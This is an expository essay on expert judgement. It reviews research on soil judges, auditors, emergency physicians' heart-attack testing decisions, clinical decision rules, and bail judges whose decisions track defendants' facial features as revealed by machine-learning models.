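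The study's abstract doesn't give the size of either improvement. Twelve people are too few to estimate it precisely, but enough to detect a change that nearly all of them share. If training did nothing, each judge would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and ten or more of the twelve would improve by luck only about 2% of the time. Nine or more would improve about 7% of the time, so that result would be much weaker evidence that training helped.

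The retest is even weaker evidence. By luck alone, all five judges would do better than at the pretest one time in 32, and they may have kept judging soil in the meantime.

All twelve students had the lecture before the practice, so the lecture may have prepared them for the practice or taken time to have an effect. They may instead have improved because they were getting used to the test, although in that case they should also have improved noticeably after the lecture. The experiment is good evidence that a lecture alone was not enough for these students, but it can't show that practice would have worked without one.

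### Why telling people is not enough

A lender who learns that blue ink is irrelevant can stop looking at the ink. A soil judge can't ignore moisture in the same way, because she may never have considered it directly. She judges by the ribbon, which moisture has already changed. To correct for that, she needs to know how a soil with 25% clay feels when it is wet and when it is drier. Such tacit knowledge is hard to teach in a lecture.

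Moisture may also have misled the students in another way. According to Purdue's manual, sandy surface soils dry out very quickly and coarse sands hold little water, so a damp soil in the field may be more likely to contain clay. A student could learn this without noticing and use dampness as a sign of clay, a shortcut that would fail after rain or when someone had wetted the sample. Gaeth and Shanteau's results are consistent with either explanation. The term "overfitting" applies only loosely to the second, as it does to the farm lender's trust in truck owners, and it doesn't apply to the first.

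Written rules for texture have a related problem because people's hands differ. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln had its soil judging team try a visual guide and found no improvement in accuracy. It recommends that each person set their own cut-offs by comparing the length of their ribbons with known clay percentages, instead of using shared cut-offs. A lecturer can warn students that moisture misleads people, but can't tell each student how much it misleads them.

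According to Lebsack, the course in Gaeth and Shanteau's experiment had students rate soil hands-on and also taught them which information was relevant. Purdue's manual likewise says that its written descriptions are not enough, and that learners should work with samples of known texture or compare their results with those of experienced people. With a known sample, a student can wet the soil to the standard consistency, form a ribbon, estimate the texture and check the laboratory result. She can then handle the soil again, knowing what she is feeling. Repeating this with many soils will show her whether she tends to guess too high or too low. To learn about moisture, she would need to handle the same soil at several degrees of wetness, so that the feel changes while the texture stays the same.

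Ordinary coursework may teach this slowly. Salley and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which college students named the right texture class 39% of the time after three weeks and 45% at the end of the semester.

Durbin also tested cognitive feedback, which tells people how they reached their answers rather than what the right answer was. People who could see which weights they were using, how consistent they were and what policy a committee followed matched the outcome more closely and were more consistent on a task that included irrelevant information. Because they received all of this together, it isn't clear which part helped. Seeing the committee's policy may have mattered more than seeing their own, since Karelaia and Hogarth found that people gain little from learning their own weights.

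### Whether experts use fewer cues or better ones

In *How much information does an expert use?* (1992), Shanteau reviewed studies of several professions and concluded that experts often use no more information than beginners. They stand out more by choosing relevant cues. In a 1987 study that he worked on, experienced auditors and accounting students relied on a similar number of cues, but the auditors gave far more weight to one of them, the effect of an error on the company's net income.

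The number of cues a judge uses is hard to measure. Shanteau and a colleague found in 1978 that livestock judges seemed to use only a few features when they rated pigs from photographs. When the judges read descriptions in which each feature varied independently, they used most of the eleven listed. In real pigs the features vary together, so a formula fitted to a judge's ratings can't show which ones the judge is looking at.

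Other studies mostly support the view that the relevance of information matters more than its quantity. Rosman, Seol and Biggs (1999), in *The effect of stage of development and financial health*, studied auditors deciding whether a company could stay in business. The more accurate auditors looked at fewer cues, and a larger share of those cues concerned liquidity, the company's ability to pay its bills. Lebsack asked 40 human resources professionals and 40 students to choose a museum curator from six candidates. The professionals looked up less information when some of it was irrelevant, while the students looked up about as much as before. He also describes a 1986 study in which medical students recalled nearly twice as many irrelevant details of a case as physicians did.

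Researchers in such studies have to decide which information is relevant, often by asking people. In the medical study, a panel of six physicians decided. Lebsack also relied on ratings of relevance, and he measured what people looked at rather than whether they chose well. Experts and the panel they agree with may share the same mistake, as the psychologists who saw suspicion in odd eyes did. The soil experiment doesn't have this weakness, because moisture is by definition irrelevant to texture.

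### Auditors with more and less experience

Auditors have to judge companies from files full of facts, many of them irrelevant. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, explains how such facts can distort a judgement. Suppose an auditor knows that a company depends unusually heavily on debt, and she puts the risk of fraud at 60%. Learning which days the company gives its staff as holidays shouldn't change her estimate, but auditors tend to lower it. Psychologists call this dilution. The usual explanation is that auditors compare the company with their mental picture of a fraudulent firm. An ordinary list of holidays doesn't fit that picture, so the company looks less suspicious.

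Shelton (1999), in *The effect of experience on the use of irrelevant evidence*, tested whether experience prevents irrelevant evidence from diluting auditors' judgements of whether a company could stay in business. The irrelevant evidence diluted the judgements of audit seniors, who are fairly junior despite the title, but not those of managers and partners.

This fits the idea that long experience teaches people which facts to ignore, though Shelton compared different people rather than following the same people through their careers. Firms don't promote staff at random, so the managers and partners may have been harder to distract from the start. Her result also concerns a judgement that auditors can check later, since a company either survives the following year or fails. They seldom get such clear feedback about fraud, because undiscovered fraud looks the same as honest accounts. Managers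 and partners might therefore still be open to dilution when they assess fraud.

Wood tested whether a checklist would protect less experienced auditors from irrelevant facts, as researchers had hoped. The participants were 140 seniors from four of the largest firms, with an average of just over three years' experience. Some used a list of "red flags" for fraud, similar to the one in professional standards. Irrelevant facts lowered their estimates of fraud risk more than they lowered those of seniors without a list. Wood thinks the list encouraged them to check how many features matched and to count everything else as reassuring. All the cues on the list were relevant, but it didn't help the seniors recognise facts that had no bearing on fraud risk.

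### Where more training made things worse

In another 1992 paper, Shanteau argues that how well experts perform depends largely on their field. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who were impressed had mainly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Soil texture is similarly stable. A sample has the same proportions of sand, silt and clay however often a student tests it, so practice with feedback can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition.

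Share prices are at the other extreme. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, asked 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students, all taking finance courses, to forecast the share prices of 31 companies. For each company, the students assigned probabilities totalling 100% to six ranges of price change. The researchers scored the forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible).

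Someone who gave all six ranges the same probability every time would have scored 0.83, which is better than the typical undergraduate's 1.15 or the typical graduate student's 1.20. The graduate students had taken more finance courses, and more of them had worked in finance. They also consulted more sources, and their forecasts varied more from one company to the next. Yates and colleagues think the graduate students were probably responding to cues that they wrongly believed to be predictive, although they may have found good cues and used them badly. The forecasts covered only one quarter, in which an unusually high 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%, but the graduate students also did worse than the undergraduates at forecasting the companies' earnings.

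## Emergency physicians who gave chest pain too much weight

Chest pain is a valid cue, unlike odd eyes in a drawing, which don't reveal suspicion, or moisture, which isn't part of a soil's texture. It is a sign of a heart attack, and physicians are right to ask about it. But the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer found that emergency physicians give it too much weight and make too little use of the rest of the patient's record.

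### Deciding whom to test

In the kind of heart attack they studied, a new blockage in a coronary artery cuts off the blood supply to part of the heart muscle. The attack can kill at once or weaken the heart for years. Doctors usually treat it with a stent, a small metal tube that holds the artery open, and prompt treatment helps. But the symptoms may be only mild squeezing in the chest, breathlessness, nausea or weakness, which acid reflux or a strained muscle can also cause.

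Two cheap tests help narrow the diagnosis. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin detects dying heart muscle. Neither can establish that an artery is blocked. A physician who still suspects a blockage can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the coronary arteries and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. From here on, "test" means a stress test or a catheterisation.

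A needless stress test wastes thousands of dollars and a needless catheterisation tens of thousands, often with a night in hospital as well. Catheterisation also involves a large dose of radiation and can damage an artery or the kidneys, or cause a stroke. But a missed heart attack can kill the patient. It is also still the top malpractice claim, according to *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023), so physicians have reason to test when in doubt to protect themselves as well as their patients.

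### What the tests found

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's working paper *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, last revised 2023) covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital, excluding patients aged 80 or over and those already known to be gravely ill. Physicians tested the patient after 2.9% of visits. About one in seven of those tested went on to have a stent or open-heart surgery, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted those tests as successful.

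They then trained an algorithm on three quarters of the patients to predict which tests would succeed. It used 16,405 facts about each patient, including age, sex, the main symptom recorded on arrival, and two years of past diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results. It used nothing that physicians learned later in the visit. The researchers checked its predictions on the remaining quarter, so it could gain nothing by overfitting. They sorted the tested patients in that quarter into five equal groups by predicted risk:

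| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients at this risk who were tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

If a year of life is worth $150,000, the tests were worth their cost on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but 62% of them were not. In the lowest group, only about one test in 90 led to treatment.

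These tests seldom found anything to treat, which makes them hard to defend even if the physicians had noticed something the algorithm couldn't detect. However, the calculation assumes that a test is useful only if it leads to treatment, so it leaves out the value of reassuring a frightened patient.

### What happened to the patients nobody tested

The last column of the table also suggests the opposite mistake, since physicians tested only 38% of the patients at highest risk. Evidence for this mistake is harder to get, because nobody knows what a test would have found in an untested patient. Researchers who study bail have a similar problem, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

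Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that taking the algorithm's predictions at face value would be a bad mistake. The predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom physicians had passed over would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that physicians had actually found in the same sample. But physicians were evidently using the ECG well. When the researchers added ECG tracings, which the physicians had seen and the algorithm had not, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

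So the researchers counted how many of the untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or were later diagnosed with heart damage over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so physicians were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6% among the 0.15% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and 6.8% among the next 0.75%.

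These groups are small, and the highest-risk one can't have contained many more than 90 visits, about 14 of which ended badly. Some of the deaths may also have been unrelated to the heart. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided the untested patients into four larger groups and left out deaths, 4.9% of the highest-risk group still had confirmed heart damage or a dangerous rhythm.

### What physicians see and the algorithm doesn't

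The high event rates show that the untested patients were in danger. But a physician who had seen the patient, heard the story and read the ECG might have recognised the danger and still had a good reason not to test. For example, a very frail patient might not survive the treatment. If such reasons explain most of the untested cases, the physicians made no mistake.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that these patients don't look frail. Their average age was 58.5, close to the 57.8 of the patients whom physicians tested, while patients with a known reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. They add that anyone suspected of a blockage should get an ECG, however frail, because it helps physicians choose drugs and decide how closely to monitor the patient. In the highest of four risk groups, 19% of patients had neither a test nor an ECG, so it seems that nobody had considered a heart problem.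 Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't prove that a test would have helped, because some of the arteries may have become blocked after the visit. An experiment that randomly chose which high-risk patients to test would settle the question, and the researchers found something that partly resembles one. The nurses who first see a patient influence what the physician hears. One nurse may mention that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another may blame the weather and not mention it. Because the nurses change from shift to shift, a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on when they arrive.

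Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts with higher and lower testing rates, adjusting for time of arrival and patients' predicted risk. On average, patients seen on high-testing shifts were no less likely to die within a year. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, however, one-year mortality was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the high-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third.

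The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Physicians tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the least testing and 32.3% in the quarter with the most. If about 27 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, then one extra test in eleven saved a life. The true benefit is probably smaller, because fewer than half of such tests lead to any treatment. Nurses who are alert to heart trouble might also give better care in other ways, but then lower-risk patients should have benefited too, and they didn't.

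The amount of under-testing is very uncertain. The lowest estimate is that physicians would add tests equal to 15.6% of the current number if every shift tested the highest-risk fifth of patients as often as the shifts that test most. The highest estimate, 99.5%, includes everyone whose test seems worth the cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 draft gave a single figure of 61%. Even with the lowest estimate, physicians would drop 62 of every 100 current tests and add about 16 for patients they now pass over.

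The researchers found the same pattern in insurance claims for 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. About 53% of the tests were not worth their cost, and the tests that doctors should have done but didn't equalled at least 18% of those they did. However, the claims contained much less detail than hospital records and had no ECGs.

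Being paid for each test could explain why physicians test too much, but not why they overlook patients in danger. Physicians on low-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less often than physicians on high-testing shifts did, and the highest-risk patients 82% less often, so they cut useful tests as well as wasteful ones. A policy of pressing physicians to test less would therefore probably leave more heart attacks undiscovered.

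### Too few cues and a stereotype

To find out why physicians misjudged the risk, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of formulas that predicted test results from more and more cues. The formula that best predicted results for new patients used 224 cues, while the one that best matched the physicians' decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger formula helped predict which tests would succeed but had no detectable relation to whom physicians tested.

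Physicians mostly gave sensible weights to the 49 cues, but they neglected many others that each mattered a little and together mattered a lot. This is underfitting, the same error made by the lender who lends to anyone with a job. The number 49 is not a literal count of what a physician thinks about, because many cues in a medical record overlap and which ones the formula includes is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison also leaves out everything physicians notice at the bedside.

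Chest pain stood out among the 49. Patients who came in complaining of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. One of two reasons Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest is that symptoms are salient, meaning they catch attention. Published cases typically begin with a phrase like "a 43-year-old man with chest pain". Physicians did give too much weight to symptoms, and some to age and sex, while giving too little to old laboratory results and vital signs.

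The other reason is that people expect a heart attack to cause chest pain. Goldman, Jarret and colleagues (1982), in *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, noted that about two thirds of patients admitted with heart attacks have chest pain. This expectation can mislead physicians. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 emergency patients have a blocked artery, and 7 of those 10 have chest pain, as do 63 of the other 990. Chest pain is then an excellent cue, because 7 of the 70 patients who have it (10%) have a blockage, compared with 3 of the other 930 (0.3%). But a physician who has the typical heart attack in mind may treat the 70 as if their risk were 30%, and overlook the 3 patients who have a blockage without chest pain.

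To test this idea, Mullainathan and Obermeyer picked out nine symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, that are more common in patients with a blockage. These accounted for most of the excess weight physicians gave to symptoms. Having the most typical symptoms raised a patient's chance of being tested about as much as a rise in risk from the middle of the range to the 98th percentile. The researchers call their evidence on causes suggestive, which seems right, since a symptom recorded by a nurse may stand in for other things the physician saw. Algorithms can also misjudge unusual patients. The model in *AI-guided refinement of coronary revascularization need*, for example, tended to miss older women with persistent breathlessness.

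The study can't show how physicians came to rely so much on chest pain. Textbooks probably contributed. Selective feedback could have kept the habit going, because if a physician mostly tests people with chest pain, most of the heart attacks she finds will be among them, and she may never learn what happened to the patients she sent home. Experience still seems to help. With each additional year since training, physicians tested slightly fewer of the lowest-risk patients and more of the highest-risk ones. This is more encouraging than Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that experts' policies match reality no better than novices', but the study compared physicians with different amounts of experience and didn't follow the same ones as they learned.

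These physicians used too few cues and gave a relevant one, chest pain, too much weight, so expert error is not always overfitting. Either error lowers G, the match between a judge's policy and reality in the lens model, as does trusting a worthless cue. A judge should stop using a worthless cue, but a physician who ignored chest pain would do worse, and one who simplified her policy further would overlook even more patients.

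### Why a simple rule can still win

There is a serious case on the other side. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people who ignore information often predict better because of it, even when using the information would cost them nothing. Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Error here means the average squared error on new cases. Fitting the same kind of rule to many different samples of past cases can give different answers. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of those answers, and variance is how widely they scatter. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict.

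Suppose a hospital wants to know how often patients with a particular combination of symptoms have a blocked artery. The true rate is 12%, and the hospital already knows that the rate for chest pain in general is 10%. If it uses the general rate, it will always be 2 points off, which gives a squared bias of 0.0004 and no variance. If it uses the rate among its last ten patients with that exact combination, the estimate has no bias, but its variance is 0.12 × 0.88 / 10 ≈ 0.0106. That is a typical error of about 10 points, so the general rate is a much better estimate. With 1,000 such patients, the typical error of the specific rate falls to about 1 point, which makes it better than the general rate. The two are equally good at 264 patients.

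This is called the bias–variance trade-off. A flexible rule can fit the true pattern more closely, but it also fits chance patterns in its sample, so overfitting is mostly a problem of variance and underfitting a problem of bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days from a year of daily temperatures in London. More complex curves fitted those days better, but a fairly simple one was best at predicting the other days. In a second example, they invented the true curve themselves, and a curve too simple to match it predicted better than a much more complex one that could have matched it exactly.

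Their favourite simple rule is take-the-best, which chooses between two options by checking cues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that separates them. Someone judging which of two cities is larger might first check whether only one has a football team in the top league. If so, they pick that city and ignore everything else. Across 20 prediction tasks, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and multiple regression used 7.7, yet take-the-best was more accurate on new cases. Counting cues with equal weights also beat regression on new cases, as Dawes had found.

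Gigerenzer and Brighton don't claim that simple rules are always best. Equal weights do well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap and there are no more than about ten past cases per cue. In some environments, take-the-best can do worse than a more elaborate version of itself. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) explains mathematically when someone unsure how reliable the cues are should stop after considering a few of them. In *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*, Collins quotes critics' view that using the extra information in some way would nearly always be better than ignoring it.

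The emergency study fits this account better than it first appears. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's best formula used only 224 of the 16,405 available facts, and using more made its predictions worse. It could use that many because it had over 5,000 past tests to learn from. A physician learns from far fewer, so it may be sensible for her to rely on a few strong cues, even though a hospital with a computer can do better.

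### Goldman's rule at Cook County Hospital

In 1982 the cardiologist Lee Goldman and colleagues used data from 482 patients at one hospital to build a flow chart for judging chest pain from nine clinical facts. At a second hospital, it identified heart attacks as well as the physicians did. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) tested a later version on 4,770 patients at six hospitals. The protocol and the physicians each detected about 88% of the heart attacks. Among patients who were not having one, the protocol correctly ruled out a heart attack in 74% and the physicians in 71%.

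The rule's advantage was small, since the physicians missed only a handful more cases than it did. Qamar, McPherson and colleagues (1999) reported a more striking result in *The Goldman algorithm revisited*. Among 762 patients with chest pain whom physicians had admitted with a diagnosis other than heart attack, 27 turned out to have had one, and the rule identified 23 of them. But we can't call this an advantage without knowing how many of the other 735 the rule would have wrongly flagged.

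In 1996 Goldman set out to predict which patients would soon develop a life-threatening complication and so need intensive care, rather than which were having a heart attack. AHRQ's *Factors identified that predict the need for ICU admission of ER patients* reports that his team derived the new rule from data on 10,682 patients and tested it on another 4,676. The rule relies mainly on the ECG, then on low blood pressure, signs of heart failure and unstable angina (new or worsening chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). Everyone in the study had chest pain, so chest pain alone could not raise a patient's score.

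Cook County Hospital, a large public hospital in Chicago, then tested the rule. *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule* (Reilly, 1999) first compared the rule's recommendations with the decisions physicians had made without it for 207 patients. The rule would have sent 65 fewer of them to beds with continuous heart monitoring, and none of the 65 had a major complication. But 27% of the patients it classed as very low risk had other illnesses that required a hospital bed, so it can't replace a physician's judgement of the whole patient.

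The hospital then made an adapted version of the rule standard practice, and *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) reported the results. Before the change, physicians sent 21% of patients without a major complication to an ordinary ward or observation unit. Among 1,008 new patients seen after the change, they sent 36% of those without a major complication there. All of the improvement came from patients at very low risk. Physicians placed 89% of patients with a major complication in cardiac beds before the change and 94% after it.

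The gain in efficiency is fairly convincing, although practice at the hospital may have changed for other reasons between 1997 and 1999. The evidence on safety is much weaker, because only about nine of the first 207 patients had a major complication, so 89% presumably means eight out of nine. The rule could therefore be somewhat more dangerous than unaided judgement or a good deal safer. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019) also gives the complication rates at Cook County for the rule's four risk groups. From highest to lowest predicted risk, they were 11%, 4%, 6% and 0.8%. The rule identified the safest patients well, but it put the two middle groups in the wrong order.

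An even simpler rule did well in rural Michigan, where physicians had been sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer) describes how Green and Mehr replaced a chart of some 50 probabilities with three yes-or-no questions. A patient with a certain change in the ECG goes straight to the unit. Otherwise, the physician asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. A third question decides the remaining cases. The three questions were more accurate than the chart and much more so than the physicians, who had done no better than chance.

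Physicians who relied on the second question would send away the kind of patient Mullainathan and Obermeyer worry about, someone with a blocked artery but no chest pain and no clear sign on the ECG. In Michigan this did little harm, since a physician had already suspected heart trouble in everyone to whom the rule applied. Goldman's rule has the same limit, since it can help physicians identify which patients are safe only among those they already suspect of having heart trouble.

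## Judges whose bail decisions followed the defendant's face

American judges who decide whom to jail before trial seem to respond to features of the defendant's face that nobody had listed among their reasons. By contrast, a physician who gives chest pain too much weight knows that she is asking about it. Two economists found these facial features by training an algorithm to predict judges' decisions from police photographs, then working out which features it used.

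### Jail or home before trial

Police in the United States make over 10 million arrests a year. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The hearing may last only a few minutes, and usually the lawyer speaks for the defendant. Most cases then take two to four months to resolve, and some take nearly a year. Defendants can lose their jobs if they are jailed, and jail makes them more likely to plead guilty, but a defendant who goes home may skip court or commit another crime.

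The law makes a bail decision largely a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, rather than a judgement of guilt or of the punishment the crime deserves. Judges generally have to consider the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a new offence. According to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), judges in New York City decide based on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Researchers can therefore compare a judge's predictions with what defendants went on to do, at least for those who were released.

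### The defendants whose behaviour nobody saw

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict misconduct from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

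Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the algorithm choose whom to jail. It could cut crime by up to about 25% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail about 42% fewer people while keeping crime at the same level. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but every other category fell too, including violent crime. The algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

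These figures depend on what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome (a "label", in machine learning). Researchers thus face selective feedback too. Suppose judges jail young men who make threats in the courtroom and release other young men with the same records. If the released men behave well, an algorithm that uses only the records will rate all such men as safe and recommend releasing even those whom judges had good reason to jail.

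Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are stricter than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Jailed | Released | Released and failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 15 |
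| Lenient judge, plus ten more chosen by the algorithm | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient one and prevents three failures to appear. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the ten it considers riskiest, six of whom failed to appear. The records show what all 90 did after release, so no one has to guess how those ten would have behaved. In the real data, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing about half as many extra people.

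This method can test only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judges do. In the larger simulation, some people whom judges jailed are also released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. The 25% and 42% figures are therefore less certain than the finding that strict judges often picked the wrong extra people to jail.

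A judge might also jail a low-risk defendant for reasons other than a bad prediction. Ashesh Rambachan looked for decisions in New York that accurate predictions could not explain, even allowing for judges' different goals. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* This doesn't mean that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan also stressed that whether replacing judges would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

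Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and it made better release decisions than the judges themselves. So when judges departed from their usual policy, they were mostly responding to something that did not help them predict misconduct. It could have been a passing mood, or something visible in court but missing from the records, such as the defendant's appearance.

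### A model that saw only the photograph

Two members of that team, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, went on to study defendants' appearance. (Mullainathan also worked on the chest pain research.) Earlier researchers had linked judges' decisions to the defendant's race, the weather, a loss by the judge's favourite football team and the defendant's birthday, but someone had to think of each possibility before testing it. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted a method that could find cues nobody had thought of.

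They used 51,751 arrests from 2017 to 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The sheriff's office there posts a mug shot of each person arrested. Police take it shortly before the hearing, so it should show roughly what the judge will see. They trained one model to predict detention from the charge, criminal record, age and sex, and another to predict it from the mug shot alone.

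Ludwig and Mullainathan measured accuracy in two ways. The first, known as AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen jailed defendant a higher score than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The two models combined scored 0.780 and the mug shot model alone scored 0.625, so the face accounted for this share of the improvement over guessing:

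(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

The second measure is the share of the variation in judges' decisions that a model explains. The two models together explained 11%, and the face alone explained 3%, so the face accounted for about 27% of the explained variation. Most of the variation remained unexplained even with all the information combined.

The differences in jailing rates were nevertheless large. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall, and the quarter whose faces the model scored highest were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter it scored lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the face, because the model's score combines everything visible in a photograph, including the defendant's sex, while the type of charge is a single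 fact.

Sex explained about a fifth of the variation in the face scores. Age, race, skin tone and four traits known to affect how people react to faces (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) added very little. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for all of these and for ordinary people's guesses about whom a judge would jail, the link between the face score and detention weakened by only about a tenth. The model was therefore using something in the face that psychologists had not yet described.

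Ludwig and Mullainathan tried many models on the same data, so their own results could have been overfitted. To guard against this, they set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until a journal had accepted the paper. The main results also held in those cases.

### Finding words for what the algorithm had learned

A model of this kind may have millions of adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to anything a person could name. Earlier regression models of a judge gave each cue a weight that anyone could read, but they included only cues that someone had already thought to record. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a way to describe in words what their model's predictions were based on.

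One standard technique highlights the pixels that most influence a prediction. For a model that estimated age, it highlighted nearly the whole face. It also could not show how a feature would have to change to make the person look older.

Comparing mug shots of jailed and released people would not have worked well either. Any two people differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to detention, so someone comparing the photos would probably notice an accidental difference, as the lender did with blue ink.

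The researchers created pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of detention. First they trained two networks against each other, one producing artificial mug shots and the other trying to tell them from real ones, until the first could produce realistic faces. Then they changed one of these faces in small steps, each of which raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, a process they called morphing. They kept the image within the range of realistic faces at every step, because otherwise it soon stopped looking like a person. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one version of a man's face and 41% for the other.

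Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people with no connection to the study to look at the pairs of images, and checked whether different people independently described the same thing. They did not interpret the pairs themselves because they worried that researchers might see their own ideas in the images, a danger they compared to the Rorschach test. They first tried the procedure with age. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

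Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces and guessed which defendant the algorithm rated more likely to be jailed. They earned money for correct guesses and saw the right answer after each one. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time, and they later reached nearly 70%.

A separate group, also given pay and feedback, guessed from real mug shots and was right only 51.4% of the time. Morphing made the cue easier to learn, but the two tasks were not equally hard. The right answer was the algorithm's prediction for the morphed pairs and a judge's decision for the real ones. Even the algorithm would rank only about 62% of random real pairs correctly.

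Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked the 54 people what differed between the faces. Nearly 40% described how well groomed the person was, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". To check that these people had not imagined the difference, 343 others rated almost 33,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Better-groomed defendants tended to have a lower predicted chance of detention. The raters often disagreed (two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14), but each photograph in the main analysis had about eleven ratings, and their average is much more reliable than a single rating.

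To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and similar skin tone, then trained a new model on these matched cases. Grooming no longer distinguished the jailed from the released, so the model had to rely on something else. They used the new model to morph faces and showed the resulting pairs to 52 new people. About 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was, and independent ratings of this feature were again linked to the algorithm's predictions.

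### Two features and the people who work in court

Both features favoured release. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had heavy faces, and the differences were larger than the one between violent and non-violent charges:

| Groups compared | Difference in share jailed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters by face score | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
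| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Violent and non-violent charges | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarters by skin tone | 4.3 |

The evidence linking release to heavy faces is stronger than the evidence linking it to grooming. When Ludwig and Mullainathan also accounted for demographics, the four psychological traits and people's guesses, the link with heavy faces hardly changed. The link with grooming fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Grooming overlaps with traits such as looking competent, so part of its apparent influence may be due to them.

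The two new features and all the known ones together explained only 27% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, so much of what it learned is still unidentified. Ludwig and Mullainathan could have repeated the procedure to look for a third feature, but they stopped because their aim was to show that the method worked.

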